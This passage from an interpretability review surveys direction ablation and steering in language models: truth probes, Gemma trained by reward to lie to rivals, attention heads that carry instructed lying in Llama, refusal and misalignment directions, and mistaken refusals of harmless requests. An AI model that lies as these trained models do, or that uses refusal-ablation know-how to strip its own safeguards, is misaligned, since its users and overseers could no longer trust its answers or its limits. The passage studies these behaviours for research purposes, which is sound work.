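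Ranking features by their dot product with the probe works badly because it ignores how active each feature is. A feature with a dot product of 0.9 but an activity of only 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while a feature with a dot product of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account and chose 16 features, deleting them changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction. So the truth direction does influence the model, but through features that can't be identified from the probe's weights alone.

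None of this made the model honest. In the case the researchers describe in detail, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Their counts imply that the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the deletion, so it was not simply reversing its judgement each time. Removing the features made it less inclined to say "True", much as a model might become less inclined to say "Yes" in Yu and colleagues' test.

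### Truth that stays readable in a lying model

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a simple game to study models that lie reliably. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a letter to each value and changes the assignment every time, so the model can't succeed by always favouring the same letter. After training with rewards for playing this way, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time.

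A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. With allies, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so the probe may have learned to predict the report. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so the true value was still readable while the model lied about it. However, the prompt states the value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it.

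Jayabahu also ablated the truth direction in models that had learned from rewards to lie and in models instructed to lie. The two groups did not differ, but the true value remained readable after the ablation. Jayabahu therefore calls the test "uninformative about use". As in Jiang's experiments with refitted probes, a model that behaves as before may be relying on information that the ablation left behind.

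Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at any strength tested. In a version of the model instructed to lie, the direction from the probe trained only on allies had a larger effect. When the true value was 1, steering along it moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the better probe's direction. Again, the best direction for detecting a property was not the one that changed behaviour most.

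Even the larger change may not be a change in honesty. The push was the same on every trial, so it could have made the model more or less likely to report a 1. Jayabahu found a similar ambiguity in a Llama model trained on the game. The model told rivals "1" every time, whatever the true value, so 46.5% of its answers to them were false, which looked like unreliable lying. Experiments that ablate truth or lying directions should therefore report results separately for each correct answer.

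### Directions that oppose the truth signal

A model may also keep giving correct verdicts because some of its components push against the truth signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. Their directions are mostly those along which individual neurons write to the residual stream, rather than differences in means.

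In each model, the researchers took the one or two neurons that most affected the verdict and replaced their activity with its value on the opposite statement. This shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%, but on average the models still favoured the right verdict.

The researchers then varied the strength of this signal and measured how much 81 directions that could receive it contributed to the verdict. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for fully reversed, the contribution of a direction is approximately

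E(λ) = a + γλ

where a is its contribution when there is no signal and γ measures how it responds. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, so they oppose the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The other 16 reinforce it. The proportion may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers selected directions associated with words for truth or falsehood.

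Suppose the main signal contributes 8λ to the correct verdict and a counterweight contributes 1 − 3λ, where λ is 1 normally and 0 when the signal is ablated. The total is normally 8 − 2 = 6, and ablation reduces it to 0 + 1 = 1. The total falls by only 5, although the signal contributed 8, because the counterweight's contribution rises by 3. An ablation can therefore understate how much a direction contributes, and the verdict may stay correct even when no backup has taken over.

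The same analysis shows what can go wrong when an ablation sets activity to zero. Suppose a truth neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model has read. For a value v, the strength of the signal is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activity on the opposite statement minus the activity on the current one. For the true statement, Δ = 2 − 6 = −4, so setting the neuron to 0 gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. This reverses the signal and doubles it. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and λ is 2, so the deletion makes the correct signal twice as strong.

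The model would then tend to call both statements false. If a direction behaved like this neuron, ablating it could produce the 100% switching rate that Yu and colleagues found, without removing truth in any useful sense. Affine ablation would avoid this problem by using the midpoint as the neutral value.

### Lying on instruction

Ideally, removing lying would delete whatever makes the model depart from the truth and leave its knowledge intact. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if they had given the model a reason to lie, and as a hallucination if they had simply asked the question. Their main test used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

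They then searched for the attention heads that reduced lying the most when their outputs were set to zero. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the rate of lying to the level of hallucination. The model must still have had access to the right answers, because it gave them once those heads were zeroed.

The effect also appeared in longer replies. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. With 20 attention heads ablated, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

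Further experiments suggest that the heads pass information through the few formatting tokens that chat models process between the user's message and the reply. When the model was told to lie about Australia's capital, its middle layers were already predicting wrong answers such as "Sydney" at these tokens. The formatting tokens take in information from the subject of the question at around layer 10 and from the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply then takes in the result at around layer 13. Blocking these steps disrupted the lying.

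So the important heads may carry the instruction to lie, much as the opinion heads in sycophantic agreement carry the user's view. Silencing them could then also make the model ignore other instructions, such as a request for a fictional biography. Huan and colleagues report that their interventions maintain performance on standard benchmarks, but such benchmarks rarely require a model to say something false, so a request for fiction would be a better control.

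Together, the 12 heads can write to as many as 1,536 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. They may all influence lying through one shared direction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Huan and colleagues computed a direction for lying at each layer by taking the differences between activations on 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and one for the truth, and finding the main direction of these differences. But they used it only for steering, adding a multiple of it at layers 10 to 15 to encourage lying or subtracting one to discourage it. Projecting the direction out of the activations while the model answers the questions from the head experiment would show how much of the lying depends on it.

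## What distinguishes behaviours that one direction controls from those it does not?

Deleting one direction stops most refusals in many chat models, and it removed up to 99% of the misaligned answers from a badly fine-tuned one. In the closest comparison for sycophancy, one direction accounted for only about 30%. There are at least five possible explanations for why some behaviours go so much more easily than others:

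- the label names one computation, whereas other labels cover several
- the model makes the choice at one point instead of throughout the answer
- the property varies along one scale
- narrow training installed the behaviour
- few other abilities use the direction

None of them fits every case.

### One label, several computations

People group behaviours under a word like "sycophancy" because they object to them for similar reasons, but a model may handle those behaviours separately. If it does, ablating one direction should remove only some of them. Sycophancy fits this prediction, since agreement and praise have separate directions and steering can change one without the other. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried to steer models on 40 datasets, most of them about a particular behaviour or attitude, and steering had little effect on some. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability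 of Steering Vectors*, they suggest that each of those labels may cover several behaviours inside the model, though the model may also have no linear representation of them, or the data may have been poor.

Refusal is a problem for this explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* divides it into 11 categories, including refusals to write hateful content, to give professional advice, to answer questions that treat the model as a person, and to act on requests that are missing too much information. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means directions for any two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category almost always had a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the lower similarity between categories.

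Adding the directions also produced different kinds of refusal. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals referred to its limitations as a text-based AI. With the direction for professional advice, all of its refusals were on ethical or safety grounds.

Arditi and colleagues may have removed only refusals of *harmful* requests, and those refusals may be a single computation. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence for a single computation is that one ablation removes it. A fair test needs a way to measure whether a behaviour is a single computation before the ablation.

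### What perpendicular directions show

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones, measuring both against harmless requests that the model answered. The direction for harmful requests was very stable. When the researchers recomputed it from random samples of 32 requests of each kind, its similarity to the direction from the full data averaged 0.96. For mistaken refusals, the average similarity to that same full-data direction was 0.10. When the reference direction came from a single small sample instead, the two figures were 0.90 and 0.21.

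Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, because their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. A low similarity between two refusal directions therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms for refusing.

Two nearly perpendicular directions can work through the same mechanism. Suppose later layers read a direction s, and two other directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with s but are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine similarity to each other is then 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. Adding enough of either one raises the component along s, which triggers the same behaviour.

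Steering vectors with low similarity may still act through the same mechanism. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) computed vectors for each of 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well, and the model is unlikely to have a separate mechanism for each way of writing the prompts.

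The result for mistaken refusals also depends on the data. XSTest is a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The direction for mistaken refusals on XSTest had a similarity of 0.53 with the main data's direction for harmful requests, but only 0.15 with the main data's direction for mistaken refusals. The XSTest direction is a rough estimate because it came from only 23 refusals, but the term "mistaken refusal" may cover several different things.

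Intervening on a model gives better evidence that behaviours are separate. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer praise selectively after removing the subspaces for both kinds of agreement.

### One choice or many

A refusal usually begins with the first words of a reply, and the rest of the reply follows from them. If this is why ablation works so well on refusal, it should also work on other choices that a model makes once per reply, and less well on behaviours that can appear in any sentence.

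How completely an ablation appears to remove a behaviour can depend on how researchers count it. Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its sentences and an ablation lowers this to 5%. If sentences are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence answer contains at least one hedge falls only from 99.9% to 64%. The ablation therefore looks much weaker when researchers count answers with hedges instead of sentences.

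The derailing experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* tests a choice that a model seems to make once. Six models received 100 everyday requests that involved a mild conflict of values, and a panel of models sorted their replies. A reply counted as a "derail" if it asked for clarification, went off task, or otherwise did not clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative. Despite the name, derailing mostly meant asking a question instead of answering, which Llama 3.3 70B did on 42 of the 100 requests. One request was to comfort a friend whose father had just died, and a model might reasonably ask for details first.

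A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether Llama would derail. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Some of this accuracy reflects the prompts themselves, since a probe on a much smaller model that had not written the replies reached 0.72. The remaining difference suggests that whether Llama would ask a question was often determined before it began its reply, though Llama may encode the prompt in more detail than the smaller model does.

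The experimenter then split the requests into halves, computed a difference-in-means direction on each half, and ablated that direction on the other half. The table gives the number of derails.

| Direction deleted at all 80 layers | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Derail direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Over both splits, derails fell from 44 to 14, a 68% drop. Each direction was tested on prompts that were not used to find it, and the two directions had a similarity of 0.82, so they seem to capture much the same thing. This is good evidence that one direction controls most of a narrow behaviour in free generation. It does not show clean removal, because some derails remained and the experiment did not test the model's other abilities.

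Refusal is harder to remove from models that write a chain of thought before answering, and in those models, compliance can be determined at many more points. This comparison adds support but is suggestive at best, because reasoning models also differ from ordinary chat models in other ways.

Emergent misalignment doesn't fit this explanation. A malicious persona can affect every sentence of an answer, but deleting one direction nearly eliminated it in one model. This is perhaps unsurprising, because directional ablation acts on every token and so can suppress a behaviour throughout the answer. True-or-false verdicts don't fit either. Each verdict is a single word, yet deleting a truth direction changed only 18.1% of Gemma's verdicts. This is a weaker counterexample than misalignment, because the experiment deleted the direction at only one layer.

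One could test the explanation by ablating a direction only at the last token of the prompt and, in a separate run, only during the reply. If the choice happens at one point, the first ablation should produce most of the effect.

### One scale or several kinds

A property that varies only in degree could need just one direction, while a choice among several categories could need more. Hiding from a linear probe which of k categories a text belongs to can require deleting up to k − 1 directions. Personas fit this prediction, since the characters in Lu and colleagues' study differed along several directions.

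A concept with only two values, or one that varies along a single scale, may not depend on a single direction. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, but ablation removed much more of the ability to recognise it in Pythia than in Llama 3, although the measures differed. Truth has only two values, but probes for particular types of truth still worked after Ying and colleagues removed 14 shared directions.

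A quantity that ordinary language treats as a single scale, such as sentiment, need not follow a straight line in activation space. Suppose very negative, neutral and very positive texts have the average activations (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference in means between the positive and negative texts is (2, 0), so ablating that direction deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Positive and negative texts now have the same average, but it still differs from the average for neutral texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes unreliable steering to this sort of mismatch, where a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This is an inference from the geometry of the activations, and the thesis does not identify the curved representations themselves.

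### Narrow training

Ablation may work best on behaviours that come from narrow fine-tuning. Training on a few thousand similar examples might change a model in one simple way, whereas a behaviour that develops throughout pretraining has more chance to become dependent on several mechanisms. Emergent misalignment is the obvious supporting example.

Some behaviours that one direction controls don't come from narrow training. The refusal direction is already present before chat fine-tuning, and the experimenter who studied derailing found it in Llama as released, without fine-tuning the model to produce it. Narrow training also doesn't guarantee that a behaviour is easy to remove. In Drake and Eberstadt's model, deleting the misalignment direction in one band of layers left nearly half of the misaligned answers.

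Another possibility is that narrow training helps mainly by making the right direction easier to find. After such training, researchers can compare misaligned and ordinary answers to the same questions without telling the model to play a part. A direction for an ordinary trait such as shyness usually comes from a model acting the part, so it may reflect the acting as well as the trait. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model narrowly to hedge and checking whether ablation removes that hedging more easily than it removes the hedging of ordinary models. They would need directions of similar quality for both.

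### Other uses of the direction

The side effects of deleting a direction depend mostly on how many other abilities use it. Ablating a unit direction r moves an activation h by |r·h|, so a researcher can estimate the disturbance beforehand by measuring this quantity on ordinary text. If it is small, as it is for the refusal direction on harmless requests, the ablation should have little effect on most other abilities. More abilities use the moral direction that Cho and colleagues studied, since reversing it also changed ratings of grammar and prices.

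But a direction with few other uses may have little use for the target behaviour either. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, for example, deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect even on the task that the probe was tracking. Ablating the refusal direction removes most refusals, even though the direction probably has some other use, given the consistent fall in TruthfulQA scores. This explanation can therefore help to predict whether a behaviour can be removed without harming others, but it is of little help in predicting whether the behaviour can be removed at all.

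### Predicting success in advance

Most work on predicting which behaviours a direction controls concerns steering. Tan and colleagues were the first to study how the effect of steering varies from one question to the next, using multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector and added it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector. At each strength, they measured the gap between two scores, the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They then fitted a line to the gap against strength, and called the slope the behaviour's *steerability*. If the gap is −1.0 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2.0 at 1, the steerability is 1.5.

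The averages hid a lot of variation. For several behaviours, steering shifted the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Part of the variation depended on whether the relevant answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", although the researchers had balanced these in the data. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that success depends more on the behaviour, or on the examples that researchers use to represent it, than on the model.

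Steerability is measured by steering, so it can't be used to predict which behaviours steering will control. Braun and colleagues therefore looked for predictors in the activations used to compute the vector. They found two by studying 36 of these multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B.

One difference is how closely the individual examples agree in direction. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it. They then measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. If half of the differences are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.71 with it. If half are (1, 0.1) and half are (1, −0.1), the average is the same but each similarity is 0.995. Behaviours with higher agreement had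 larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. The researchers measured this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. With means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives d′ = 4 and almost no overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, and a random example with the behaviour then scores higher than a random one without it only 76% of the time, assuming normally distributed values. Better separation was also associated with larger and more reliable effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the same relationship for separation along a probe's direction.

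Agreement is easy to confuse with the *stability* of the average. Suppose all the individual differences have length 1 and their average similarity to the true mean difference is a. The mean then has length a, and the variation around it adds about (1 − a²)/n to the squared length of an average over n examples. The similarity between this average and the true mean is therefore roughly

a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/n)

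For a = 0.5 and n = 32, this is 0.96, the same as the stability of the refusal direction across samples of 32. So researchers can estimate the refusal direction reliably, but individual requests might still agree with it only moderately. In the thesis, most of the 36 behaviours reached a stability above 0.95 with 150 examples, although many were hard to steer.

These predictors come from one fairly old model choosing between two answers, so it is uncertain how well they apply to free generation.

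### From steering to ablation

Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to methods that project activations, such as the affine method of Marshall and colleagues. Low agreement between examples' differences may make ablation less effective too. If an example's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the deleted direction, ablation leaves 87% of its length. If two examples have differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), ablating their mean, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). These remainders average to zero, but later layers might still use each one.

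A direction that steers a behaviour well may not remove it when ablated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested both adding and ablating the 11 refusal directions. The steering test used harmful requests, half of which the unmodified models had refused. The ablation test used only requests that the models had refused. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the 11 directions.

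| Model | Harmful requests refused after adding a direction | Refusals stopped by ablating a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 0–14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 14–39% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 1–74% |

Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse more, while ablating most of them had a modest effect. The earlier example with the shared direction s explains how this can happen. If r has a cosine similarity of c with s, adding αr raises the component along s by αc, and a researcher can make up for a small c by choosing a larger α. Ablation has no such setting. If an activation contains x units of s and nothing else along r, the component that remains after ablating r is

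x − (cx)c = (1 − c²)x

With c = 0.32, adding ten units of r raises the component along s by 3.2, but ablating r removes only 10% of that component. Steering can therefore work with a direction that only loosely matches the one the model uses, while ablation needs a close match.

The directions were also less interchangeable under steering than they appear in the table. The steering strength used for Gemma made the model refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones. At three-fifths of that strength, it refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests, depending on the direction.

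The ablation results also need caution, because two of them are hard to reconcile. The researchers report that ablating the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated them but left 30–50% of the refusals of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. In the test summarized in the table, however, ablating the direction from their main safety category stopped only 2–14% of refusals.

The gap between the two operations is smaller for derailing. In the first split, subtracting 12 units of the derail direction at one layer eliminated all the derails, while ablating the direction at every layer left 9 of 21. Twelve units is about the length of a typical activation at that layer, so the subtraction probably pushed the model well past the point where it stops derailing.

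Researchers could test whether agreement and separation predict successful ablation by measuring both for a range of behaviours and then ablating each direction. The model would have to show each behaviour without steering, which many existing datasets do not guarantee.
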